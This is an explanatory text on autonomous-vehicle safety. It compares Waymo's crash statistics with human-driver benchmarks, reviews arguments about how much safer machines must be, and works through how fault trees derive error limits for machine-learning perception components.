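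Under-reporting distorts the comparison in the same direction. The US road safety agency NHTSA estimates that people don't report 32% of injury crashes to the police, whereas Waymo must report even minor ones to NHTSA. To correct for this, the human benchmark uses the number of police-recorded injury crashes divided by 0.68. Without this correction, the benchmark would be about 2.6 instead of 3.77, and Waymo's advantage would shrink from 82% to about 74%. The 32% is a national estimate, and Waymo acknowledges that it may not be accurate for every city.

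Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, accounted for under-reporting by filtering the reports on automated cars and leaving the human figures unchanged. They work for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by US insurers. They read the accounts of 736 incidents from 2021 to 2024 and asked whether a reasonable person would have reported each one to the police if the car had no expensive sensors or well-known company name on it. They answered "yes" or "maybe" for 22% of the incidents. They could calculate a rate only for Waymo, because no other company publishes its mileage. Waymo's driverless cars had 64 such crashes in about 50 million miles, or 1.28 per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers. Waymo's rate was 68% lower (95% confidence interval 60% to 75%).

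These judgements greatly affect the result. Of the 64 crashes, 39 were "maybe", and without them the reduction would be 88%. Counting all 372 incidents in the sample that involved Waymo's driverless cars would instead give a rate of 7.4 per million miles, 83% *higher* than for human drivers. Anyone who counts raw incident reports is making this comparison, but it is unfair because it compares every scrape involving a Waymo car with only those human crashes that people reported to the police.

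The two analyses also disagree strongly about how dangerous human drivers are in San Francisco:

| | Waymo | Teoh and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Driverless miles, all cities | 271 million | 50 million |
| Human comparison area | County, weighted towards streets the taxis use | Whole urban area, including Oakland |
| Treatment of under-reporting | Raises the human count | Removes minor driverless crashes |
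| San Francisco, human injury crashes per million miles | 6.71 | 1.27 |
| San Francisco, Waymo injury crashes per million miles | 0.67 | 0.31 |
| Reduction in San Francisco | 90% | 76% |

The human rates differ by a factor of five. Without Waymo's correction for under-reporting, they still differ by a factor of more than three, probably mostly because of the choice of streets. But even the least favourable combination, Waymo's own injury count against the lower human rate, gives 47% fewer injury crashes. The direction of the result is therefore much more certain than its size. Comparing cities by percentage reduction can also mislead. Waymo's cars have more injury crashes per mile in San Francisco than in Phoenix, yet the reduction is 90% in San Francisco and 71% in Phoenix, because the human benchmark in San Francisco is more than three times as high.

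Waymo's advantage in injuries is partly due to its cars sometimes driving with nobody inside. The Waymo was empty in 31 of the 64 crashes, and 25 of those 31 caused only property damage, compared with 18 of the 33 crashes with someone on board. Waymo replies that crashes in which an airbag opened also fell by 82%, a measure that does not depend on how many people were in its car. Teoh and colleagues say that exposing fewer people to crashes is a real benefit to the population, unless robotaxis add enough traffic to cancel it.

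### How much the miles say about deaths

Waymo does not publish a separate comparison for deaths, because it has not driven far enough for a statistically significant result. On the streets that Teoh and colleagues studied, human drivers were involved in 4,895 fatal crashes in 222 billion miles, or 2.2 per 100 million miles. Waymo's driverless cars had none in 50 million miles, but human drivers would average only about 1.1 over that distance, and they would have none about one time in three by luck alone.

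Human drivers would be involved in about six fatal crashes over 271 million miles. Suppose a driverless fleet whose true rate was half that of human drivers had three over the same distance. A fleet as dangerous as human drivers would have three or fewer about 15% of the time, so the result would be weak evidence that the driverless fleet was safer.

The fall in serious injuries is good indirect evidence of fewer deaths, since most of what prevents a serious injury also prevents a death. Waymo has also reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, in simulation. Its software avoided all of them when it replaced the driver who started the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. But a learned system may kill in ways that human drivers do not, and a collection of human crashes contains no examples of these.

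Crash rates also leave out some safety failures. A November 2026 opinion piece in Streetsblog points out that they do not count incidents in which vehicles block ambulances, pass stopped school buses or misread a police officer's signals. In July 2026, NHTSA warned of a pattern of driverless vehicles getting in the way of emergency services. If an ambulance is delayed, a patient can die without the death appearing in crash statistics.

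### The case for deploying early

If driverless cars are even slightly safer than human drivers, each year of delay leads to avoidable deaths. Nidhi Kalra and David Groves's RAND report *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) uses a model to estimate how many. In one scenario, Americans can buy self-driving cars in 2020 that are 10% safer than the average driver. The cars improve to about 90% safer by 2035 and account for 80% of all miles 40 years after their introduction. By 2070 they have saved 1.1 million lives. In the other scenario, regulators insist on nearly perfect cars, which delays their introduction until 2040. Buyers trust these cars more, so they reach 80% of miles in only 30 years, but by 2070 they have saved just 580,000 lives.

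Kalra and Groves ran 500 scenarios for the introduction of self-driving cars. Introducing them early saved more lives than waiting in most scenarios in the short term, and in all of them in the long term. Early introduction replaces human drivers sooner, and it also gives the cars' software more driving experience to learn from, so the cars improve faster.

The harm from a stricter rule depends largely on how long it delays the cars. The difference of 520,000 lives between the two scenarios comes from a twenty-year delay. If the delay were two years, the loss would be far smaller, especially since few people own the new cars in the first years. The learning argument is also weaker if developers can improve the software almost as quickly with simulation and supervised test drives.

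Kalra herself names another difficulty. A backlash after one crash could stop the whole industry, even if the car was relatively safe, and that might cost the most lives of all. She concludes that the right threshold is probably somewhere between "just better than average" and "nearly perfect". Her concern was realistic. Teoh and colleagues recall that a single crash was enough to end a driverless programme twice, at Uber after a pedestrian's death in 2018 and at Cruise after one of its cars dragged an injured pedestrian. (Kalra's husband ran a self-driving company when the report came out, which RAND disclosed, saying that it had no influence on the work.)

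The 2020 scenario never happened, because nobody sold cars that were 10% safer and could drive themselves everywhere. Waymo expanded slowly, city by city, and already has far fewer crashes than human drivers on the streets where it operates. For Waymo, at least, regulators now have to decide how far to let the system spread, which is a different choice from the one in the model.

### Ten times safer, and never worse

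Families for Safe Streets, a US organisation of people who were injured or lost relatives in traffic, published a stricter proposal in June 2026. Its "Gain & Guard Rule", which Families for Safe Streets' *Safety First, Always* sets out, has two parts that a driverless system must meet before full commercial deployment:

- **Gain:** rates of deaths, injuries and crashes at least ten times lower than for human driving, averaged over all the operating conditions for which the system has approval and weighted by how much it drives in each.
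- **Guard:** no increase in these rates in any single set of operating conditions.

Marco Conner, a policy counsel, argues in Streetsblog's *Driverless Cars Could Save Tens of Thousands of Lives* that human driving is the wrong standard for driverless cars because it killed more than 40,000 Americans in 2023. He compares using this standard to judging a new seat belt by whether it works as well as no seat belt. Commercial aviation is up to 1,000 times safer than driving per passenger-mile, which he attributes to government regulation. His long-term goal is for driverless cars to be 100 times safer than human drivers.

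Miller, who contributed to the proposal and endorses it, argues that requiring a tenfold improvement is not too much because he thinks Waymo already achieves it. A tenfold improvement means a 90% reduction. Waymo exceeds that for serious injuries, where a 95% reduction makes its cars about 19 times safer. But it has only 82% fewer injury crashes, which makes it about 5.6 times safer, and by the IIHS measure of police-reportable crashes it is about three times safer. Waymo has the best published record of any company, but it would fail the rule if regulators applied it to injuries and crashes as written.

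The proposal addresses Kalra and Groves's argument by staging deployment. A system two or four times as safe as human drivers could run in supervised pilot projects, and only full-scale deployment would require a system ten times as safe. This would preserve much of the learning that early deployment provides, but it would not save as many lives, because a system five times as safe as human drivers would still be limited to small-scale use while people kept driving in its place.

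The second part of the rule deals with a problem that no average can solve. Suppose a system has 5% of the human crash rate in dry weather, 30% in rain and 200% in night-time fog (the figures are invented), and these conditions make up 90%, 9% and 1% of its driving. If human drivers crash equally often in all three, the weighted average is:

0.9 × 0.05 + 0.09 × 0.3 + 0.01 × 2 = 0.092

The system is almost eleven times safer than human drivers on average, and twice as dangerous in fog. It passes Gain and fails Guard.

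Proving such a failure is hard because a narrow set of conditions contains few crashes. One per cent of Waymo's miles is 2.7 million. Over that distance, we would expect about 0.6 serious-injury crashes at the human benchmark rates and about 1.1 from a system twice as dangerous, a difference too small to detect. For crashes with any injury, the expected numbers are about 10 and 20, and that difference is detectable. Miller therefore recommends judging each set of conditions by injuries, crashes, insurance claims and traffic violations, but not by deaths. He also wants states to agree in advance on how to divide the conditions and on a minimum sample for each. Otherwise one unlucky crash could disqualify a good system, or a company could divide its conditions so finely that no result ever counted.

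Even a system that passes Guard could have a detector that keeps missing people in dark coats. The proposal therefore also requires manufacturers to show that their systems detect people equally well regardless of skin tone, age, body type or mobility aid. This requirement applies directly to the learned component, and developers can check whether it is met without waiting for injuries.

### What people accept from machines

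The public seems to want machines to do much better than humans. Liu, Yang and Xu (2019) surveyed 499 people in China for *How Safe Is Safe Enough for Self‐Driving Vehicles?* One group rated how acceptable they found various frequencies of harm from human-driven cars, and another group rated the same frequencies for self-driving cars. The researchers fitted a curve for each group and found that self-driving cars had to be four to five times as safe as human-driven cars for the same share of people to accept them.

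Liu, Wang and Vincent, in *Self-Driving Vehicles against Human Drivers*, repeated the survey with 549 people in South Korea and found a ratio of 5.5 for deaths, against 4.7 in China. The ratios for injuries were lower, at 4.0 in South Korea and 2.4 in China. But the same data give a reason not to use these answers as limits. Half of the Korean respondents accepted at most 1 death a year per 100,000 people from *human* driving, and the actual rate was about eight times higher, so by their own standard they should have rejected the roads they already used. The survey is better evidence of how people rank self-driving and human-driven cars than of how much risk they will accept.

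Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2021), in *How safe is safe enough?*, suggest that people compare self-driving cars with an inflated view of their own driving. In the first of three studies, they asked 1,745 Americans how safe a self-driving or human-driven taxi would have to be before they would ride in it. Only 11% would ride in a self-driving car that was 10% safer than the average driver. Participants also estimated what share of accidents would be avoided if everyone drove as they did, and the median answer was 66%. Those who thought they drove more safely demanded more safety. Participants were also less willing to accept a machine than a human driver when both were 75% or 90% safer than average.

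The scale in the first study had no option for people to rate themselves worse than average. It is also possible for most drivers to be safer than average. For example, if a tenth of drivers cause half of all crashes, the other nine-tenths have a crash rate 44% below the average. In the second study, Shariff and colleagues avoided both problems by asking people what share of other drivers they were safer than, and again found that people rated themselves far too highly. In the third study, they tested whether correcting people's self-image would lower their demands, and concluded that these biases are very hard to shift.

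Medical staff show a similar gap. On the first day that a Copenhagen hospital used an AI program to diagnose osteoarthritis in knee X-rays, the program got the first patient wrong. Lenskjold, Nybing and colleagues then asked staff in the radiology department what error rates they would accept from humans and from AI (*Should artificial intelligence have lower acceptable error rates than humans?*, 2023). On average, the 44 respondents in the analysis accepted errors in 11.3% of cases from humans and 6.8% from AI. In earlier tests, human readers had been wrong in 10% to 14% of such cases and the program in 13%. The staff therefore wanted the program to make about half as many errors as it or their human colleagues actually made.

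The sample was small and came from one department, and everyone answered the question about humans first. Lenskjold and colleagues also excluded one person who would have accepted an 80% error rate from AI. Including that person would narrow the gap from 4.5 to about 3.3 percentage points. But larger surveys have had similar results. In *A survey of clinicians on the use of artificial intelligence*, from 2021, 64% of respondents wanted AI for disease screening to outperform the average specialist, and 80% wanted the same of AI that helps specialists with a diagnosis.

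More recent evidence is mixed. In *The acceptability to patients with macular disease to have retreatment decisions*, published in January 2026, patients with an eye disease ranked different ways of deciding on their treatment. The error rate and a second check mattered far more to them than whether a human or an AI made the decision, and they hardly minded which of the two did the checking. People may prefer a human when asked directly about humans and machines, but care much less about this when they have to weigh it against accuracy.

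The type of error also matters. In *Patient and staff acceptability of an artificial intelligence software* (2026), British hospital staff said before a trial of AI on chest X-rays that they preferred false alarms to missed cancers. After using the software, few found the number of false alarms acceptable. People's answers about a hypothetical error rate may change after a few weeks of working with it.

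Public opinion about driverless cars has not simply followed the crash statistics. The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety (2026) found that Americans had become more comfortable with fully automated trains but less comfortable with robotaxis. Few can judge from experience, since more than nine in ten had never ridden in a driverless car as of February 2026, according to Pew Research Center's *5% of Americans say they’ve ridden in a driverless car* (2026). In a University of Texas at Austin survey, three in four Americans wanted to be able to take control if something went wrong, and the same proportion thought communities should have a say in how AI is used in transport.

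### Bias or good reasons?

In *Why We Demand Perfect Machines Yet Tolerate Human Carnage*, the neurosurgeon Jonathan Slotkin (2026) considers the stricter demand a double standard that leads to deaths. He describes a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, when Waymo's cars stopped at dark junctions and blocked traffic. The incident made the news even though the cars hit nobody, while the deaths of about 115 Americans on an average day in crashes with human drivers do not.

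Part of the demand is clearly bias. A driver who overrates their own skill will refuse a car that would make them safer. In an experiment with 292 Chinese students, Liu, Wang and Vincent described either a taxi driver or a self-driving car that was exactly as safe as the average human driver. The students found the self-driving car's risk less acceptable because they trusted it less, not because they feared it more.

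But low trust can be rational. The students had only the researchers' word that the car was as safe as a human driver, and people outside such experiments have only a manufacturer's statistics, which describe past performance. Waymo pools the miles from all its software versions because dividing them would leave too few for each, so its record of 271 million miles includes miles driven by software that is no longer in use.

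This uncertainty justifies a margin, but the margin should depend on the evidence. A regulator could require the pessimistic end of the confidence interval, not just the best estimate, to beat the human benchmark. In the IIHS data, Waymo still has 60% fewer police-reportable crashes at the pessimistic end over all four cities. In Austin alone, where the cars had 2 crashes in about half a million miles, the data could not support any claim. Under this rule, the margin would shrink as the miles accumulate, unlike a fixed factor of five or ten.

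Another reason for caution is that a machine can make the same error in many patients. In *Women's perceptions and attitudes towards the use of AI in mammography*, a Swedish interview study, participants forgave radiologists for missing a cancer much more readily than they forgave AI. Most felt that to err is human. Two argued, more convincingly, that one radiologist who misses a few cancers in a day does limited damage, while a fault in an AI program is repeated in every patient it affects. This repetition concentrates the harm, but it does not make the machine worse on average, because a measured error rate already includes repeated errors. It therefore supports a rule like Guard more than it supports requiring a tenfold better average.

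Another reason to expect more of machines than of humans is that machines are easier to improve. It is hard to make tired and drunk drivers safer, but a manufacturer can correct a known weakness in every car it runs. If a company can make its system ten times safer than human drivers at reasonable cost, the British ALARP principle would already forbid it to stop at 10% safer. This is a reason to make the company keep improving its system, but not to keep its cars off the road in the meantime if the people who would otherwise drive are more dangerous.

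## How does a risk limit for a system become an error limit for one component?

A rule such as "ten times safer than human drivers" applies to a whole vehicle. The team that trains the pedestrian detector needs to know how often the detector may fail. Safety engineers derive that limit from the vehicle's limit. They identify how the vehicle could cause harm and which failures would lead to that harm, then give each failure a share of the probability of harm that the vehicle's limit allows.

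### Dividing the limit

Engineers usually do this with a fault tree. At the top is an event that must stay rare, such as a shuttle hitting a pedestrian without braking. Underneath are the failures that could cause it, and gates join them. Under an OR gate, any one failure is enough to cause the event above. Under an AND gate, all of them have to happen together. For two independent failures with probabilities p₁ and p₂:

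OR gate: 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂), or very nearly p₁ + p₂ if both are small

AND gate: p₁ × p₂

An engineer who knows how often each part fails can calculate how often the event at the top occurs. In allocation, the engineer instead starts with the limit for that event and chooses failure rates for the parts that combine to no more than the limit.

Take the town's shuttle fleet again. If it may cause no more deaths than the minibuses did, its limit is 0.024 deaths in 400,000 hours, or 6 × 10⁻⁸ deaths per hour. An allocation might then run as follows (the remaining figures are invented):

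1. The engineers reserve a third of the limit, 2 × 10⁻⁸ deaths per hour, for pedestrians whom a shuttle hits without braking. The rest covers all other accidents.
2. One such collision in five is fatal, so they can allow 10⁻⁷ collisions per hour.
3. Three failures could each cause a collision, so they sit under an OR gate and their shares add up. The brakes get 1 × 10⁻⁸ per hour, the software that decides when to brake gets 4 × 10⁻⁸, and the detector gets 5 × 10⁻⁸.
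4. A missed pedestrian leads to a collision only if someone steps into the shuttle's path, which happens once in ten hours, and fails to get clear, which happens one time in ten. These conditions sit under an AND gate with the miss itself. If p is the chance of a miss, 0.1 × 0.1 × p = 5 × 10⁻⁸, so p = 5 × 10⁻⁶.

The detector may therefore overlook one pedestrian in 200,000, where overlooking means failing for the whole encounter and not just for one frame.

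Steps 2 and 4 rest on measurable facts, but steps 1 and 3 are choices. The engineers could have given the detector 8 × 10⁻⁸ and the braking software 1 × 10⁻⁸, and the arithmetic would still have worked. A sensible team gives the largest share of the allowed risk to the part that is hardest to improve, which is often the machine-learning component.

Multiplying probabilities under an AND gate also assumes that the events are independent. The people a camera misses may be walking in the dark, where they are slower to judge the shuttle's speed. If half of them, rather than a tenth, fail to get clear, the same detector causes five times as many collisions as the tree predicts. A human supervisor raises the same problem. In *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021) let engineers account for human oversight and redundant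 parts when setting a component's requirements, but they also want the allocation to reflect automation bias, people's tendency to trust a machine too readily.

In the car industry, allocation often gives a component a safety grade instead of a probability. Under ISO 26262, a component that needs only ordinary quality management gets no safety grade and is labelled QM. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026) uses a driver-assistance system to argue that a perception component labelled QM can still contribute to a hazard when nothing in it has broken. A QM label is therefore a poor reason to leave a learned component without an error limit.

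### Finding the failures

A fault tree contains only the failures that somebody thought of. In *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021) begin their search for failures with a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), a systematic method from the chemical industry. A group of experts applies guide words such as "no", "too late" and "wrong value" to each flow of data or control in the system, and writes down possible causes, consequences and remedies for every deviation.

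Their example, which they ran in a simulated tank, is an underwater robot that inspects pipelines and power cables. The robot has to recognise every object on its list, avoid collisions, keep a safe distance and dock by itself. The experts apply "wrong value" to the data that flow from the object detector to the path planner. The cause is a misclassification, and the consequences range from erratic navigation to a collision with the pipeline. The remedies include acoustic guidance, a greater distance when the classification is uncertain, and a minimum reliability for the classifier on critical objects. If a remedy adds a requirement to the original list, the experts repeat the analysis.

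A deviation in a HAZOP table may have several causes and consequences, so engineers cannot copy the table directly into a fault tree. Dong and colleagues first write out each hazard as a chain of events, such as one that starts with a misclassified object and ends with a robot too close to it. Each chain becomes one path through the tree, with the cause at the bottom and the consequence at the top, and the engineers add gates where paths meet.

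Finally, the engineers adjust the probabilities at the bottom of the tree until the one at the top is tolerable. If the network cannot meet its required error rate, they retrain it or improve other parts, then repeat the calculation. Real projects work this way, but a team whose network cannot get below a 1% error rate can still reach a tolerable result on paper by assuming better brakes. The result is meaningful only if separate evidence supports the figures for the other parts.

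The example also lacks a figure for the top of the tree. Dong and colleagues suggest using the record of the divers and remote operators who do such inspections now, but they warn that this data may be scarce and urge the industry to collect it. Without it, the workflow shows which errors matter and how they spread, but it can't set an error limit for the classifier.

### Twelve images of a sign

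Pai's aircraft example does give numbers at every level, from the system to the component. It adapts a design that Dmitriev, Rhein and colleagues used for a case study in *Safety Assessment of a Machine Learning-Based Aircraft Emergency Braking System* (2024). While the aircraft taxis, a network searches images from a forward-facing camera for signs that mark no-entry areas. When it finds one, the system warns the crew. The pilots are supposed to see the sign anyway, so a faulty warning counts as a minor failure, with a limit of 10⁻³ per flight hour.

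The fault tree for a faulty warning contains hardware faults and errors by the network. Pai leaves out mistakes in the conventional software, as is normal in aviation. The branch for signs that the network misses receives 4 × 10⁻⁴ per flight, a tenth of the full limit of 4 × 10⁻³ for an average four-hour flight. An average flight passes two no-entry signs, so the limit for each is 2 × 10⁻⁴, or one missed sign in 5,000. Pai states this as the limit per taxi operation.

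The network has several chances to detect each sign. At the highest taxiing speed, 15.4 metres per second, the aircraft covers about 46 metres while the pilot reacts and another 20 while it brakes. The system has to work from 85 metres away, which leaves about 19 metres, or 1.2 seconds, for detection, and the network processes 12 images in that time. A simple rule confirms the sign if the network detects it in at least 6 of the 12, in any order, so the system fails to confirm a sign only when the network misses it in 7 or more.

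Let m be the chance of a miss in one image. If the images are independent, the binomial formula gives the chance of failing to confirm the sign:

P(sign missed) = Σ C(12, i) · mⁱ · (1 − m)¹²⁻ⁱ, for i from 7 to 12

C(12, i) is the number of ways to choose i images out of 12. The result equals the limit of 2 × 10⁻⁴ when m is about 0.124. Pai sets the requirement at 0.1 to leave a margin, which lowers the chance of missing a sign to 5 × 10⁻⁵, a quarter of the limit.

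The network may miss a sign in one image out of ten, even though the system may miss only one sign in 5,000, because the system misses a sign only if the network misses it in at least seven of twelve images. At m = 0.1, the network misses the sign in 1.2 images per approach on average. The chance of missing it in seven particular images is 0.1⁷, or one in ten million. There are 792 ways to pick seven images out of twelve, so the chance of at least seven misses is below one in 12,000. Because this chance varies roughly with the seventh power of m, halving m reduces it about a hundredfold.

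The figure of 0.124 also depends on the confirmation rule. Under the formula, the maximum acceptable miss rate would be about 0.17 if the rule required five detections and about 0.08 if it required seven. However, requiring fewer detections makes it easier for a false alarm to get through. Pai leaves false alarms for later work and acknowledges that this omission makes the requirements too optimistic.

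### When the images fail together

The twelve images show the same sign through the same lens, in the same light, within little more than a second. If low sun makes the sign unreadable in the first image, it will probably do so in the second. Suppose the misses are completely dependent, so that the network either detects the sign in all twelve images or misses it in all twelve. A miss rate of 10% per image is then also 10% per operation, which is 500 times the limit.

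| Miss rate per image | Signs missed if images are independent | Signs missed if all 12 fail together |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 4 × 10⁻³ | 0.2 |
| 0.124 | 2 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.124 |
| 0.1 | 5 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.1 |
| 0.05 | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.05 |
| 0.0002 | 10⁻²³ | 2 × 10⁻⁴ |

If all the images fail together, the network may miss a sign in only 0.02% of images, and the confirmation rule contributes nothing.

Real sequences lie between the two columns, but even slight dependence can push the failure rate far above the limit. For example, a network might miss the sign in every image on 1% of approaches, perhaps those with the sun directly behind the sign, and miss 9% of images independently on all the others. Its overall miss rate is 10%, as required, but it fails on slightly more than 1% of approaches, about 50 times the limit. Almost all of those failures occur on the approaches where it misses every image.

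The formula becomes less credible as the consequences of failure get worse. For a catastrophic failure with a limit of 10⁻⁹, the same twelve images and the same rule would allow a miss rate of about 2% per image, which many networks could reach. But the system would meet its limit only if events that blind the camera for a whole second occurred no more than once in a billion approaches, and testing on single images could not establish that.

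Pai concedes the dependence but replies that the model only sets requirements, which testers must then check on real sequences. The reply is sound because those requirements begin with the limit of 2 × 10⁻⁴ per taxi operation. A component that misses fewer than one sign in 5,000 on real approaches is good enough, no matter how its errors cluster.

However, the reply removes most of the per-image limit's importance. The network with the blind spot meets the limit of 0.1 and is unsafe. Another network might miss the sign in the five most distant images of every approach and find it in the other seven. Its miss rate would be 42%, about four times the limit, but it would always confirm the sign. A miss rate of 0.1 per image is therefore neither sufficient nor necessary for the system to meet its objective. Pai describes the requirements as the tolerable worst case, because random behaviour lies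 between perfect and consistently wrong behaviour. This does not follow for the per-image limit alone, because clustered misses do more harm than random ones at the same rate.

The number is still useful as a target during development, when a team has plenty of single images and few complete approaches, but it needs other requirements alongside it. Burton suggests that a component's requirements can also limit the number of successive errors and call for errors to be spread equally across classes of input. Either condition could have exposed the blind spot. Pai's list includes a similar limit, a "tolerable miss ratio" of 0.187 for each run of twelve images, calculated from the average number of misses plus one standard deviation. This limit would allow only two misses in twelve if it applied strictly to every run. Even a network with independent misses at the permitted rate of 0.1 would exceed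 it on one approach in nine, so testers would first have to decide how often a run may do so.

### Other derivations, other numbers

Dmitriev and colleagues studied almost the same system, with the same aircraft, camera and safety objective, but arrived at a more lenient limit of 0.19 per image, about one and a half times 0.124. Pai reports that they required only five detections and used the Poisson distribution, while acknowledging that the binomial would be more precise. The Poisson distribution approximates the binomial well when misses are rare, but it allows for more than twelve misses in twelve images, which is impossible. Most of the gap comes from the confirmation rule, since the binomial formula with five detections already gives a limit of 0.17. At 0.19, the same formula gives 4 × 10⁻⁴ missed signs per operation, twice the number allowed. Neither team had yet considered how errors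 cluster when it calculated its limit.

In an example for the British standards body BSI, *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components*, Hawkins (2025) starts from a permitted number of missed stop signs per 1,000 miles. Dividing this by the number of stop signs on a typical 1,000 miles gives the permitted chance of missing any one of them. Hawkins then uses the frame rate, the braking distance and the number of detections that the decision software needs to derive a requirement that the network detect stop signs correctly in 95% of the frames in which one is within 80 metres. Hawkins doesn't state the permitted number of misses, so readers can't retrace the calculation. The requirement also allows the network to miss some signs completely, because a detector that recognises nineteen stop signs in every frame and never recognises the twentieth would score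 about 95%.

Shahbeigi, Hawkins and colleagues (2025) address the clustering of errors more directly in *A Case Study on Defining Traceable Machine Learning Safety Requirements*. Their car keeps to the centre of its motorway lane, and its probability of leaving the safe area must be below 10⁻⁸ per hour. They allocate a little under half of that, 4.7 × 10⁻⁹, to the perception system misjudging the car's position by more than 0.66 metres for more than 143 consecutive frames. From this they derive a minimum accuracy of 0.889 per frame for the network that finds the lane markings.

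They also model errors that build up from frame to frame, with each error making the next more likely. The required accuracy then rises to 0.973, which permits only a quarter as many wrong frames. They still keep 0.889 as the headline requirement, citing other safeguards and test results, but use the stricter figure for their separate limits on recall (at least 0.910 of real markings found) and precision (at least 0.995 of reported markings real). They leave the full derivation to a later paper, so it is hard to say how far the other safeguards justify the lower figure. For errors that recur whenever the same circumstances return, they don't use probabilities. Developers must remove these errors and repeat the safety process if validation finds any. This position is more cautious than Pai's, but it deals only with the errors that testers find.

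When a failure would be catastrophic, some engineers trace the hazard to the neural network but set no error limit for it. *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* (Paul, Prince and colleagues, 2026) studies a hypothetical system that keeps an aircraft on the centre line after landing. Three cameras feed three copies of the perception system. The hazard analysis traces wrong steering to misleading position data, and the misleading data to a network that meets disturbances missing from its training data. The requirements for the network include training data that cover all known variations in its input, but no permitted error rate. The flight management system must also announce a failure if all three position estimates disagree for ten cycles in a row.

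This avoids false precision, and Paul and colleagues acknowledge that a network may give a wrong answer to a normal image. But without a number, the network they used is hard to judge. Its squared error was four to six times as large at night as in other light, and none of the listed requirements determines whether that is acceptable.

### One network from camera to steering

All these derivations need a perception component to which the limit can apply, but some newer driving systems don't have one. *Testing Between the Test Cases* (2026) describes end-to-end driving, in which a single network turns camera pixels directly into a driving command. Under ISO 26262, by contrast, engineers allocate requirements to components whose failure modes they can list.

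In the shuttle example, the detector and the braking software would merge into one component with a joint share of 9 × 10⁻⁸ collisions per hour. This limit is no stricter than before, but it is much harder to work with. A detector either reports a pedestrian or doesn't, whereas a steering angle can be judged only by what happens over the next few seconds. A team can also test a detector on thousands of recorded encounters, but a network that drives changes what its camera sees next, so a recording stops being valid as soon as the network steers differently from the original driver. The team then has only a limit for the whole vehicle, which allows one collision in 11 million hours.

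Some designs keep part of the old structure. *Toward Fully Autonomous Driving* (2026) predicts that the current module-by-module approval of vehicles will reach its limits in full autonomy, and proposes an architecture that combines end-to-end learning with modules that engineers can inspect. Engineers may also be able to measure some errors in a network without such modules. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) uses TransFuser++, an end-to-end driving model that also outputs obstacle detections and lane estimates, and passes these outputs to a separate safety layer. An engineer could set a maximum miss rate for the detections. However, the driving command need not follow from them, so the network might report a pedestrian and still not brake. The maximum miss rate would therefore limit the errors that reach the safety layer, but not the errors in the driving.

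Other papers allocate requirements to life-cycle stages instead of components. *UniSTPA* (2025) presents a hazard analysis for end-to-end driving that covers the stages of training as well as operation. One hazard arises if training leaves the network poor at detecting small debris on a motorway, and another if the final optimisation rewards fast cruising at the expense of safe merging. *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (2025) splits the safety argument for an end-to-end system into requirements, verification and validation, and the period after deployment. Both give developers a list of things to check, but neither can replace a fault tree as a source of error limits, because a training stage has no hourly failure rate.

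A mathematical bound on a component's output avoids the need for an error rate. *Testing Between the Test Cases* applies a method that takes a range of possible inputs, such as the same road in thickening fog, and calculates limits that the network's steering angle cannot exceed. If every angle within those limits is safe, the guarantee is stronger than any measured error rate. It covers only disturbances that engineers can describe mathematically, which excludes cases such as a pedestrian in an unfamiliar costume.

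According to the survey *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), the evidence for end-to-end systems is so far mostly benchmark scores, and practical systems will probably need a separate mechanism to monitor or constrain the network while it drives. This would restore an AND gate to the fault tree, and engineers could set a limit for the monitor even if they can't divide the network. How much that relaxes the demands on the network depends on how often the network and the monitor fail at the same time. *End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures* (2026) finds no single best design, but rates modular systems highest for safety-critical uses with limited computing resources. A manufacturer that has to justify a number to a regulator has a further reason to keep perception separate, even if a single network would drive more smoothly.

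## Which errors lead to harm, and how is their effect calculated?

Engineers use a fault tree to work downwards from a limit on harm to a limit on errors. They can also work upwards by measuring the errors a component makes and calculating how often those errors would end in a collision. This calculation requires more than the error rate, because most errors do no harm and a few are very dangerous.

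### What makes an error dangerous

Standard scores for object detectors count every miss equally. A detector loses as much for missing a parked car 50 metres away in the next lane as for missing a car 10 metres ahead on a collision course, as Kaul, Bultmann and colleagues (2026), in *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving*, point out. They measure instead how hard the car would have to brake. For an object moving at constant speed:

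required braking = Δv² ÷ 2(R − Δv · t)

Δv is the speed at which the car closes on the object, R is the distance at which it detects the object, and t is its reaction time, here 0.3 seconds. A car that approaches a stationary vehicle at 10 metres per second (36 km/h) and detects it at 50 metres has to brake at only 1.1 m/s², which is gentle. At 20 metres it needs 2.9 m/s², at 10 metres 7.1 m/s², and at 8 metres 10 m/s², about the most that tyres can deliver. A one-second miss therefore hardly matters at 50 metres, but at 20 metres it turns moderate braking into an emergency stop.

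Kaul and colleagues scored three detection systems on two collections of recorded drives, and 65% to 93% of the errors fell below the study's thresholds for a critical error. They measured the effect of false alarms by adding up the speed a car would lose by braking for objects that were not there. On one collection, one system reported about 10% fewer nonexistent cars than another, but these false detections lasted longer, and a car braking for them would have lost 51% more speed in total. Comparing only the number of false alarms would therefore have favored the system whose false alarms slowed the car more.

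The criticality scores still overstate the danger because the calculation ignores lanes. In one collection, about 90% of the missed cars rated critical were outside the automated car's path, typically more than 20 metres to the side. Kaul and colleagues recommend using the scores to find errors worth examining, but advise against using them for certification.

The effect of an error also depends on what the driving software does next. *Failure Analysis of Safety Controllers in Autonomous Vehicles Under Object-Based LiDAR Attacks* (2025) describes simulated motorway driving in which the car's perception system lost the vehicle ahead for more than 0.4 seconds. The car crashed in 27.3% of runs, each time after detecting the vehicle again. The controller treated the vehicle as a new object and began braking 0.6 seconds late on average.

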